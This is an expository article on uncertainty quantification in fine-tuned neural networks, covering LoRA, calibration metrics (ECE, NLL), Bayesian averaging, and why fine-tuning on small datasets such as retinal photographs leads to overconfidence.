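# Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned neural networks: why adapting a pretrained model often costs calibration, and how to restore it

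## Adapting a pretrained network and judging its uncertainty

Uncertainty quantification is the part of statistics and machine learning that studies how much to trust a prediction. With neural networks, the question often arises after adaptation. Most hospitals, laboratories and companies don't have enough labelled data to train a large network from scratch. They start instead from a pretrained model, which someone else has trained on a large general dataset, and fit it to labelled examples of their own task, called the target dataset.

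Huang and Razavian (2026) studied a typical case in *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models*. One of their target datasets has 329 photographs of the retina, each graded for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina's blood vessels. The five grades run from no disease to the proliferative stage, and the mild grade has only 16 photographs. They took five large image networks, some pretrained on general pictures and some on medical ones, and adapted each to predict the grade.

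For a new photograph, such a model returns a grade, such as "moderate". An ophthalmologist deciding on a referral also needs to know how often the model is right when it gives its answer this much probability, whether "severe" can be ruled out, and whether training on another 329 photographs would have led to a different answer. *An early evaluation of MedSigLIP in thyroid cytology*, which compares image networks on thyroid cell samples, describes sending cases with low confidence to an expert for mandatory review. Confidence here is the probability the model gives to the answer it ranks first. This scheme helps only if errors are frequent when confidence is low, and fine-tuned models are often overconfident.

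### Ways to adapt a network

A neural network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Most layers multiply the incoming numbers by a matrix of weights and then apply a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts these weights. The last layer, the head, turns the network's internal description of the input (its features) into one score per class. The head from pretraining has the wrong classes for the new task, so adaptation usually begins by replacing it.

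Linear probing trains only that new head. It takes little compute, and sometimes it is the only option. Huang and Razavian, who used it throughout, note that developers of medical models often release only the features, not the weights, to protect patients' privacy. Even the head has many parameters relative to the data. The networks in their study produce 1,024 features per image, so a head for five grades has 5,120 weights and five offsets to learn from 329 photographs.

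With linear probing, no head can recover a distinction that the fixed features have lost. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) names fine-grained tumour segmentation and rare disease detection as tasks that often need more than linear probing. In *Revisiting 2D Foundation Models for Scalable 3D Medical Image Classification* (2025), two pretrained networks reached AUCs of 0.654 and 0.702 with linear probing on one task with three-dimensional scans, and 0.899 and 0.919 when all weights were trained. (The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5.)

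Full fine-tuning trains every weight, starting from its pretrained value, to improve the fit to the target dataset. It is the most flexible choice and uses the most resources. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. Fully fine-tuning GPT-3 for ten tasks produces ten sets of 175 billion weights to store.

Their alternative, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, rests on a hypothesis: the change that a network needs for a new task is much simpler than the network. Take a weight matrix W₀ with n_out rows and n_in columns. LoRA leaves W₀ fixed and adds a correction, the product of two thin matrices:

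h = W₀x + BAx

Here x is the input to the layer and h is its output. The matrix A has r rows and n_in columns, and B has n_out rows and r columns. A reduces the input to r numbers and B maps these to the n_out outputs, so the correction can act along only r directions. The number r, called the rank, is usually small. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two was enough for GPT-3, whose matrices have a full rank of up to 12,288.

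Hu and colleagues fill A with random values and B with zeros, so BA is zero and training starts exactly at the pretrained model. They also multiply the correction by a constant divided by r, which reduces the need to retune other settings when the rank changes. After training, the user can add BA to W₀ and store the sum, so the adapted network runs as fast as the original.

The full matrix has n_in × n_out weights, while a correction of rank r has r(n_in + n_out). *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) used rank 8 for Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion weights and attention matrices of 4,096 by 4,096. Each of these matrices has 16,777,216 weights, and its correction has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, which is 256 times fewer. The corrections for the whole model have roughly 6 million trainable weights, far fewer than 7 billion but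 still far more than the few thousand examples a target dataset may contain.

The best method for prediction depends partly on the amount of training data. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) cites an experiment by Dutt and colleagues on a skin-lesion dataset, in which LoRA predicted better than full fine-tuning once the training set was cut to about 80% of the available images. BitFit, an even lighter method that trains only the offsets in each layer, came out ahead only below 20%.

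All these methods normally produce a point estimate, a single setting of the weights. Many other settings may fit 329 photographs about equally well, but ordinary training discards that information.

### From scores to probabilities

The raw score that the head produces for a class is its logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K for K classes into probabilities:

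pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the logits for the five retinal grades, from none to proliferative, are 0, −1, 2, 1 and −1. Their exponentials are 1, 0.37, 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37, which sum to 11.84, so "moderate" gets a probability of 7.39 / 11.84 = 0.62 and "severe" gets 0.23. Doubling every logit keeps the grades in the same order, so the predicted label is still "moderate", but its probability rises to 0.86 and that of "severe" falls to 0.12. The scale of the logits therefore affects confidence but not accuracy, and much of the later work on calibration relies on this.

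Training requires a loss, which measures how bad a prediction is. Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy, which for a single example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true class. If the photograph shows moderate disease, the loss is −ln 0.62 ≈ 0.47 with the original logits and 0.15 with the doubled ones. If it shows severe disease, doubling the logits raises the loss from 1.47 to 2.15.

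Cross-entropy is a sensible target for probabilities because its expected value is lowest exactly when the model recovers the true conditional probabilities (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*). For example, if a yes/no outcome has a true probability of 0.3, a forecast of q has an average loss of −0.3 ln q − 0.7 ln(1 − q). This loss reaches its minimum of 0.61 at q = 0.3, compared with 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.76 at q = 0.1. The guarantee applies to the average loss over the whole population, but training minimises the average over the target dataset, and the two can differ greatly when there are few examples.

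### Noise in the outcome and shortage of data

A forecast of 0.3 can reflect noise in the outcomes or labels, or gaps in what the model has learned. Two patients with identical records may fare differently, and two experts may grade the same photograph differently. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, and more examples don't remove it. A model fitted to 16 mild cases makes uncertain predictions partly because 16 cases give little information about what mild disease looks like. This part is called epistemic uncertainty, and by the textbook definition it goes away with enough data.

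Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this definition conflicts with the field's standard measure of epistemic uncertainty. The proof uses a small example with two types of input, 0 and 1. The label for type 0 is a fair coin flip, and the label for type 1 is a fixed hidden bit. The model sees only type 0 examples in training but must predict a type 1 label. Its uncertainty comes from ignorance, not noise, because a single type 1 example would reveal the bit. Yet no number of additional type 0 examples would reduce that uncertainty.

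The example is artificial, but a clinic can face a similar problem. If all 329 photographs came from one make of camera, more photographs from that make might do little for patients photographed with another. Young also considers a version in which a small share of the training data is of the missing type. More data then helps, but the number of examples required is inversely proportional to that share.

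The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that a model that tracks additional hidden factors can explain variation that a simpler model has to treat as noise. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the two terms lead to contradictions and proposes a different framework. The distinction can still help someone adapting a model decide whether to collect more examples, as long as it is clear which examples and for which model.

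### Calibration and how to measure it

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Guo and colleagues write the condition as P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1, where Ŷ is the predicted class, Y the true class and P̂ the confidence. Calibration is a property of groups of predictions and can't be checked on one case, because a single prediction is either right or wrong.

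Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the condition into a number. The user sorts the predictions into groups with similar confidence, usually 10 to 20 ranges of equal width. In each group the gap is the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

where n_m is the number of predictions in group m and n the total. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions, 60 at confidence 0.95 and 40 at 0.65. Of the 60 it gets 48 right, an accuracy of 0.80 and a gap of 0.15. Of the 40 it gets 24 right, an accuracy of 0.60 and a gap of 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. Both groups are overconfident, though the number alone does not show the direction. Papers often write such a value as 11%. On the 329 retinal photographs, Huang and Razavian's five linear probes had ECEs between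 about 5% and 11%. The thyroid study mentions 5% as a working threshold for good calibration in medical imaging, while granting that no universal threshold exists.

The ECE depends a good deal on how the predictions are grouped. If the model in the example got 30 of the 40 less confident predictions right instead of 24, that group would be underconfident by 0.10 rather than overconfident, and the ECE would be 0.13. With all 100 predictions in one group, the errors would partly cancel. Average confidence would be 0.83 and accuracy 0.78, so the ECE would fall to 0.05. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) identifies this cancellation as one of two sources of error in the estimate. The other is sampling, since even a perfectly calibrated model will, by chance, show a gap of about 0.10 on average in a group of ten predictions at confidence 0.8.

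Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how predictions are grouped by confidence. In *Understanding Model Calibration*, Pavlovic (2025) calculates it for nine predictions about pictures of cats, dogs and toads. The ECE is 0.104 with five confidence ranges and 0.18 with ten, or 0.24 with ten if a confidence of exactly 0.70 counts towards the higher range. Better grouping reduces this dependence but cannot eliminate it. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no estimator of the squared version of calibration error, with or without groups, can be consistent without assumptions about the data.

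ECE also doesn't measure whether a forecast is informative, which Lane (2025) lists first among seven drawbacks in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*. If 60% of cases are positive, a model that ignores its input and always reports 0.6 has an ECE of zero, even though it can't distinguish one case from another. Lane also notes that standard ECE assesses only the top class. If a model gives "moderate" a probability of 0.6 for a retinal photograph, the ECE is the same whether most of the remaining 0.4 is on "severe" or on "none", although the difference matters a great deal to the patient.

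For these reasons most studies report negative log-likelihood (NLL) alongside ECE. NLL is cross-entropy averaged over held-out examples. It is a strictly proper score, meaning that its expected value is best only when the model predicts the true probabilities, so a model that always predicts the base rate scores worse than it could when the inputs support better predictions.

Confident errors dominate NLL. If we treat the 60 predictions at 0.95 as yes/no forecasts, each of the 48 correct ones adds 0.05 to the total and each of the 12 wrong ones adds 3.00, so one fifth of the predictions account for 94% of the total. The average is 0.64. If the model had assigned 0.80 to all of them, in line with its accuracy, the average would have been 0.50. Lane warns that a single example can move the whole score, which is a problem when some of the reference labels are wrong. NLL also mixes accuracy with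 calibration, so we cannot tell from a poor value which of the two is at fault.

The retinal study shows why it helps to check both ECE and NLL. Of the five models, one version of RETFound, a network pretrained on 1.6 million retinal photographs, had the best ECE (4.8%) but the worst NLL (1.43, against 1.19 to 1.23 for the others). Predicting the training set's grade frequencies for every photograph would give an NLL of about 1.44 if the test photographs had the same mix of grades, so by that measure this model was barely more informative than the base rate.

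### One patient, three targets

Calibration is one of several things people mean by valid uncertainty. Suppose a patient's true risk of relapse within a year is 0.3, meaning that out of a very large number of patients with exactly this record, 30% would relapse.

For this patient, a model that uses the whole record gives a calibrated probability of 0.3 for the outcome. That probability doesn't indicate how much data supports it.

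A prediction set is a list of outcomes meant to contain the one that happens. At 95%, the set for this patient is {yes, no}, because {no} would be correct for only 70% of such patients and {yes} for only 30%. For a patient with a risk of 0.02, {no} would be enough, since it would be correct for 98% of such patients. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, observes that when yes/no outcomes are noisy, the uninformative set {yes, no} is often the only valid one, even for someone who knows the true probabilities. The usual guarantee holds on average over patients, not for each one, so a method may cover the outcome less than 95% of the time for some patients and more for others.

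In practice, too, better calibration may not make prediction sets smaller, as Huang and Razavian found when they applied two standard corrections to their models' probabilities.

A confidence interval is a range for the risk itself, which is a fixed but unknown average. Suppose the data include 110 patients with this same record, of whom 33 relapsed. A standard 95% interval for the risk is then 0.22 to 0.39. Over many repeated samples, about 95% of the intervals computed this way contain the true risk. With 1,100 patients and 330 relapses, the interval narrows to 0.27 to 0.33. The prediction set remains {yes, no}, because more data makes the estimate of the risk more precise but doesn't reduce the noise in the outcome.

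In practice, no two patients have exactly the same scan, so a network must estimate a patient's risk from similar cases. This makes the confidence interval by far the hardest of the three to obtain. Barber shows that if a method guarantees coverage for any data distribution, and inputs never repeat exactly, its interval for the risk must also contain the outcome itself (0 or 1) at least as often as the stated rate. If every patient's risk were 0.3, Barber's bound implies that a 95% interval would have an average length of at least 0.92, however large the sample. This limit does not apply to prediction sets, where guaranteeing coverage for any distribution requires only that the order of the examples carries no information.

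A short interval for the risk therefore always rests on assumptions, for instance that similar patients have similar risks. *HIFI* (Chen, Yu and Li, 2026), which constructs such intervals for fine-tuned models, also requires the estimate's systematic error to be negligible next to its random variation. If a network consistently puts this patient's risk at 0.45 and that value is wrong, its intervals will still lie around 0.45, and measuring the random variation more precisely will only make them narrower.

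### Prior, posterior and averaging

Bayesian methods spread probability over many settings of the weights instead of choosing a single best one. They start from a prior, a distribution that expresses how plausible each setting is before seeing the target data. Yang and colleagues, for example, place a bell-shaped prior centred on zero over the LoRA weights. Setting all of these weights to zero leaves the pretrained model unchanged, so this prior favours models close to it. The researcher chooses the prior's width, which controls how easily the data can move the model away from the pretrained one.

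The posterior is the distribution over weights after the target data. Bayes' rule gives it up to a constant:

P(weights | data) ∝ P(data | weights) × P(weights)

The data shift probability toward settings that fit them well. With little data the posterior stays broad and resembles the prior, and with more data it usually concentrates. A range that holds 95% of the posterior probability for some quantity is a 95% credible interval. For the patient above, a prior that treats all risks as equally plausible, combined with the 33 relapses among 110 patients, gives a credible interval of about 0.22 to 0.39, practically the same as the confidence interval. If the prior instead counts as much as data from 100 earlier patients, 10 of whom relapsed, the interval becomes roughly 0.15 to 0.26 and misses the true risk of 0.3. A 95% credible interval is correct given the prior, the model and the data,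 but it isn't guaranteed to contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. With plenty of data and a reasonable model, the two kinds of interval often agree.

To predict, a Bayesian method averages over the posterior instead of picking one setting:

P(y | x, data) = ∫ P(y | x, weights) P(weights | data) d(weights)

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network, so people draw several settings from an approximate posterior, run the model with each, and average the resulting probabilities. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for such methods, uses ten draws. If half of the draws give the patient a risk of 0.02 and the other half 0.58, the average is 0.3. Ordinary fine-tuning would have returned only one setting, and so a risk of either 0.02 or 0.58, with no sign that the alternative fitted the data equally well.

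The average forecast would also be 0.3 if every draw gave 0.3, but the individual draws distinguish the two situations. The standard measure compares entropies. A forecast's entropy is its expected cross-entropy if the forecast is true. The average forecast of 0.3 has an entropy of 0.61 in both situations. When all draws agree, each also has an entropy of 0.61, so all the uncertainty counts as noise. When they split between 0.02 and 0.58, their entropies average only 0.39, and the remaining 0.22 counts as epistemic. This remainder is the measure in Young's proof, so a large value does not guarantee that more examples of the same kind will reduce it. The calculation also requires draws that represent the posterior fairly. If the approximation covers only settings that give forecasts near 0.02, the average will be close to 0.02 and the epistemic part close to zero.

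## Why pretraining tends to produce calibrated probabilities

Base models, which are language models that have only been pretrained, are often well calibrated, although nobody trains them for calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes them as reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and adds that later tuning hurts calibration even when accuracy improves.

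The usual explanation starts with the cross-entropy loss, whose expected value is lowest when the model predicts the true probabilities. This makes it a proper loss, so a model that minimised it over all possible functions would be calibrated. But real networks have limited capacity and training only roughly minimises the loss, so properness alone can't explain why a network that is right 60% of the time should assign its answers 60% probability.

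### Calibration as the absence of an easy gain

A much weaker condition is enough. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model forecasting a yes/no outcome is perfectly calibrated exactly when no rule that changes its forecasts based only on their values would lower its expected loss. One such rule is "whenever the model reports 0.7, report 0.6 instead".

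If events forecast at 0.7 happen 70% of the time, 0.7 is already the best single forecast for that group, and changing it can't lower the average loss. If they happen 60% of the time, 0.6 is the unique best forecast, so replacing 0.7 with 0.6 must lower the loss. With cross-entropy, the group's average loss falls from 0.696 to 0.673. A model can be calibrated in this sense and still be far from the true probabilities of individual cases.

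Minimising the loss within a restricted family of models may not produce calibrated probabilities. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with a single input x. In the "no" class x is spread evenly between −3 and 1, and in the "yes" class between −1 and 3, so the true probability of "yes" is 0 below −1, 0.5 in the overlap and 1 above 1. Logistic regression has to fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these steps. The best such curve gives 0.80 at a point where the true probability is 0.5, and 0.85 at a point where it is 1. A simple re-mapping of the forecasts would lower the loss, but logistic regression can't express it. Linear probing has the same limitation, because it is logistic regression on the features of a pretrained network. It can scale all its logits together, but it can't correct only the forecasts near 0.80. A deep network can add such a correction in its later layers.

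The relation also holds approximately. For cross-entropy, Błasiok and colleagues prove that if no smooth, bounded adjustment of the logit would lower the loss by more than g, the calibration error is at most √(g/2). They use a smoothed error that avoids the grouping problem of ECE. To guarantee an error of at most 0.10, such adjustments must be able to lower the loss by no more than 0.02. The example of 0.7 and 0.6 is close to this limit, since its gap of 0.10 raises the loss by only 0.023. Training therefore has to come quite close to the optimum for the bound to guarantee a small calibration error.

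### From single forecasts to written answers

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend this reasoning to language models, which write text instead of reporting one probability per class. A model asked for the capital of France may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. The researchers therefore sample 50 answers to each question, group those with the same meaning, and take the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 0.7. They count the model as correct if the largest group matches the reference answer.

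If a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 0.7, a simple adjustment would improve it. On each of these questions, the adjustment multiplies the probability of every answer in the largest group by 0.64, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. This lowers the group's total from 0.7 to 0.6 and the average loss by the same 0.023 as before, without requiring knowledge of which questions the model gets wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that large-scale pretraining should already have made an improvement this simple.

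Their central theorem is that a model is perfectly confidence-calibrated on a distribution of questions if and only if no adjustment of this type lowers its expected cross-entropy on that distribution. These adjustments include every rule that raises or lowers the largest group by an amount that depends only on the confidence.

The proof relies on cross-entropy being convex in the logarithms of the probabilities. As an adjustment begins to take effect, the slope of the loss is the average of (confidence − correctness) × (size of the adjustment), where correctness is 1 or 0. If confidence matches accuracy at every level, all these slopes are zero, so by convexity no adjustment can lower the loss. If they differ at some level, a small adjustment in the right direction lowers it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler version with a single adjustment,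 which rescales all text probabilities above a threshold. The magnitude of the slope then equals the paper's measure of miscalibration.

The theorem doesn't show that any trained model meets the condition. Nakkiran and colleagues need two more steps to show that, and they label both as conjectures with partial support.

One explanation for this calibration is that no adjustment a base model could easily learn would lower its loss further. The best evidence is *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023), which proves a similar result for networks that come close to the lowest loss possible for their size. The proof does not show whether ordinary gradient training finds such networks.

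The other step concerns which adjustments are easy to learn. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so to make "Paris" answers less likely it must change the probabilities of the first token, before any answer exists. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the adjusted probability of a token is proportional to the old one times 1 + c·g, where g is the chance that an answer continuing from this token will end up in the largest group, and c depends only on the confidence (it is −0.36 in the example). A model that can already compute g needs only a small additional circuit to make the adjustment. This proves that the adjustment is easy to represent, but not that a model will learn it during training.

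Together, these steps lead to the testable prediction that a base model should be calibrated on questions where it can predict the distribution of its own answers before writing anything. It does not need to predict which answer is correct.

### Base models, tuned models and written-out reasoning

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 evaluations of models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. They used two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (grade-school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level), and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. They put five solved examples in each prompt and asked for a short answer, a full sentence or, in mathematics only, a chain of thought (reasoning written out before the answer).

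Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or in a sentence. This held even for models with a billion weights or fewer, and more accurate models weren't better calibrated. The instruction-tuned models were often miscalibrated and usually overconfident. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, show the same contrast on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning.

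Reinforcement learning rewards good answers instead of penalising improbable ones, which encourages overconfidence. Suppose that, given what a model has learned, one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 40% chance. A model that gives the answers in those proportions is right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while one that always gives the first answer is right 60% of the time. A reward for correct answers therefore favours a confidence of 1.0 in the first answer, while cross-entropy favours 0.6.

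Comparing three models of one lineage helps to separate the effect of the training objective from that of further training. The models are the base model Mistral-7B, a version fine-tuned with cross-entropy on example responses, and a version of that model trained further with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO uses pairs of responses and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one, which is not a proper loss for the answer. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and supervised models were both better calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues write in their ICLR abstract that "instruction-tuning procedures" systematically break calibration, but this comparison suggests that the cause is DPO rather than instruction tuning in general. However, it covers only one lineage, and the DPO model also received more training and different data.

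Some of the largest calibration errors may come from problems with answer format rather than poor judgement. On the competition problems, each of the six tuned Qwen3 models has a calibration error of about 0.9 or more in one of the answer styles. An overconfident model can have an error that large only if it repeats nearly the same answer every time and is almost never right, and either cause could produce that pattern.

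Chain of thought broke calibration in base models too, but it made them underconfident rather than overconfident. On grade-school problems, the most common final answer was almost always right, but it often appeared in only a modest share of the 50 samples. The same models were calibrated on the same problems when they had to answer immediately. This fits the theory, because a model that needs to work through a problem can't predict its final answer from the question alone.

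To test that explanation directly, Nakkiran and colleagues trained rank-8 LoRA adapters to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of final answers the base model would give, using five Qwen2.5 models and three answer styles on GSM8K. Where the adapter predicted poorly, calibration was also poor. The check is attractive in practice because it needs no correct answers. However, most of the poorly predicted cases among the 15 model-style combinations involved chain of thought, so the correlation may largely reflect the difference between chain of thought and the other answer styles.

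These results cover only the calibration of the top answer's probability. The argument doesn't extend to the full distribution over answers, because there are too many possible adjustments for training to learn them all. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, 2025) examined calibration over long texts by comparing the entropy of generated text with the models' log loss on human text, which should match. As the generated text gets longer, its entropy per step drifts upward, and larger models accumulate this error about as fast as smaller ones.

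### Pretrained image networks

Image classifiers have a more mixed record. Small networks in the early 2000s were well calibrated, the larger ones that Guo and colleagues studied in 2017 were overconfident, and many recent ones are well calibrated again. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) tested whether pretraining affects the adapted model. They pretrained a network on a reduced-size version of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, then fine-tuned all its weights on three smaller tasks and compared the results with those of the same architecture trained from scratch. The table gives a version of ECE whose groups adapt to the data.

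| Target dataset | Trained from scratch | Pretrained, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 2.9% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 10.3% | 2.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 7.0% | 2.9% |

For Tiny ImageNet, the 200 overlapping classes were removed from the pretraining data, so the gain doesn't come from having seen the same categories. Part of it may come from shorter training on the target data, since the pretrained networks made 10 or 20 passes over the target dataset and those without pretraining made 100. Each CIFAR dataset has 50,000 training images, far more than a typical medical target dataset.

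Hendrycks and colleagues compared two ways of producing an adapted model, and pretraining worked better. They didn't compare a pretrained model with itself before and after adaptation, so their result doesn't conflict with the claim that fine-tuning often worsens calibration.

Mohta and Raffel (2021), in *The Impact of Domain Shift on the Calibration of Fine-Tuned Models*, found that pretraining improves calibration less when the pretraining and target data come from different domains. Hendrycks and colleagues saw little change when they pretrained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. The root-mean-square calibration error on CIFAR-10 was 3.1% with places, 2.9% with ImageNet and 6.4% without pretraining. But both sources consist of everyday photographs, and retinal images or cell samples differ far more from these.

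Pretraining also seems to help calibration when the data change after adaptation. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) reports that classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained networks were substantially better calibrated on shifted data than classifiers trained from scratch, even when the latter received a strong correction after training. Based on an analysis of model size, the paper attributes the improvement to pretraining rather than to larger networks.

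### Low loss on which data?

Błasiok and colleagues offer an explanation for why calibration has been uneven in vision models. Their theorem is about the expected loss on a population, not the training loss. The image classifiers of the 2010s were trained on small datasets for many passes, until they fitted the data perfectly, so a low training loss was weak evidence of a low loss on new images. Large language models are often trained on each text only about once, so lowering the training loss is almost the same as lowering the loss on new text.

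Developers' habits widen the difference. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that people who train language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises, while people who train classifiers care about the error rate and often keep training as the held-out loss gets worse.

The theorem also implies calibration on a particular population, such as trivia questions, only if the model has no easy gain left on that population. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining data is broad enough for this to hold on each of their four datasets. They would not expect it to hold on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common human misconceptions.

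The goal of fine-tuning a network on 329 retinal photographs is a low loss on future patients. Suppose the network learns to grade nearly all its training photographs correctly, but is right on only 60% of the future cases where its confidence is 0.7. Lowering its confidence would reduce the loss on future patients, but fine-tuning uses only the training photographs, and raising its confidence would reduce the loss on those.

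## Why fine-tuning on few examples produces overconfidence

The best-supported explanation of overconfidence after fine-tuning is that confidence keeps growing even after the network fits its training labels. Other explanations involve the size of the head, fine-tuning's damage to the pretrained features, and the many other weight settings that fit the same data equally well.

### Logits that keep growing

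Take a classifier for a yes/no outcome. Its margin z is the logit of the answer it ranks first minus the logit of the other answer, and its confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Suppose it gives every case the same margin, and gets all the training cases right but only 75% of new ones. The training loss is then

training loss = ln(1 + exp(−z))

A wrong answer costs z more than a right one, so the average loss on new cases is

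test NLL = ln(1 + exp(−z)) + 0.25z

The training loss keeps falling as z grows. The test NLL is lowest at z = 1.10, where confidence equals accuracy, and rises beyond that.

| Margin z | Confidence | Training loss | Test accuracy | Test NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.750 | 0.287 | 75% | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 75% | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 75% | 1.26 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 75% | 2.50 |

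In this example, the training loss and the test NLL fall together until z = 1.10. Between z = 1.10 and z = 5, the training loss drops almost to zero and the test NLL more than doubles, while accuracy doesn't change. Once confidence passes about 0.92, the test NLL is worse than the 0.69 that a constant forecast of 0.5 would get. Someone who watches only the training loss and the accuracy will notice nothing wrong. Cross-entropy is a proper loss, but minimizing it keeps the model calibrated only while the training loss tracks the population loss.

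The example assumes that the network can fit every training label, which is easy with a small target dataset. The retinal networks produce 1,024 features for each of 329 photographs. If the 329 feature vectors are linearly independent, as they typically are when features outnumber photographs, a linear head can fit any assignment of grades to the photographs, even a random one. So even linear probing, which has far less freedom than full fine-tuning, can drive the training loss towards zero unless the user penalises large weights or stops training early.

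The margin z grows more slowly as it gets larger, because the slope of the training loss is 1 minus the confidence, which for large z is about exp(−z). In the simplest case, plain gradient descent therefore needs about 150 times as many steps to reach a margin of 10 as to reach 5. Adam, a common optimiser for fine-tuning, rescales its steps when gradients become small, so growth slows much less.

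*No Free Efficiency* (2026) cites the general result that gradient training can keep increasing margins on separable data after the training error reaches zero, but notes that this doesn't alone imply poorer calibration. A margin of 5 corresponds to 99.3% confidence, which is appropriate if the model is right on 99.3% of new cases. Overconfidence appears when confidence rises faster than accuracy, so the question is whether this happens in real fine-tuning.

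*Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion weights, on five sets of questions with fixed answer options. The last column below adds ECE to accuracy. The sum equals the average confidence if all the calibration error is overconfidence. Otherwise, it is an upper limit on the average confidence.

| Target dataset | Training examples | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE |
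|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, small | 580 | 78.0% | 20.5% | 98.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 81.4% | 16.5% | 97.9% |
| WinoGrande, medium | 2,258 | 84.5% | 14.8% | 99.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 4,452 | 84.8% | 11.2% | 96.0% |
| BoolQ | 8,427 | 90.1% | 9.5% | 99.6% |

Accuracy varies by 12 points across these datasets, but the implied confidence is always between 96% and 100%, as one would expect if logits grow until confidence is nearly 1 regardless of accuracy. The two WinoGrande rows are the best comparison because they share a task. With four times as much data, accuracy rose by 6.5 points and confidence barely changed. This suggests that a small dataset increases overconfidence mainly by keeping accuracy low, since confidence approaches 1 either way. However, Wang and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models, which are often already overconfident, so fine-tuning may not have caused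 all of the calibration error.

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) closely replicated the ARC-Challenge result in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 on the same questions and got 81.3% accuracy with an ECE of 17.2%. They also trained an image network from scratch on CIFAR-10 and split the images into certain and uncertain groups by the network's confidence after 60 passes over the data, when it was best calibrated. With further training, confidence on the uncertain images rose until it nearly matched confidence on the certain ones. Many low-confidence images had features near the class boundaries after 60 passes, but hardly any low-confidence images were left after 200.

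Studies of other pretrained models find the same drift toward overconfidence. *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025) measures how far the logits of a model that matches images with text have moved from their pretrained values after each training pass. Accuracy improved quickly at first, while the logits barely moved. Later training changed confidence more than it improved accuracy. Some of the fine-tuned models were underconfident in places, so the drift isn't universal. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports that the probabilities models assign to their own written answers often rise from one training pass to the next even as the answers get worse.

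### Familiar examples and the size of the dataset

If growing margins cause overconfidence, training on examples the model already gets right should hurt calibration most, because only a larger margin can further reduce their loss. Wang and colleagues tested this, although their starting point was different. They sorted the OpenBookQA questions into known ones, which the model could answer before fine-tuning, and unknown ones. They built six training sets of equal size, ranging from all unknown to all known.

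Calibration got worse as the share of known questions rose, and the harm was already visible at one fifth. When the model trained on known questions, test accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps but confidence kept rising, whereas with unknown questions accuracy and confidence rose together. All six training sets were the same size, so the difference can't be due to the number of examples.

This is the most direct experimental support for the logit-growth account in fine-tuned language models. An uncomfortable implication is that more of any target dataset will be familiar to a better pretrained model. Discarding familiar examples does not reliably improve calibration. When Wang and colleagues deleted a quarter of them, calibration improved on ARC-Challenge but worsened on OpenBookQA. Deletion also shrinks the dataset, which may offset the benefit.

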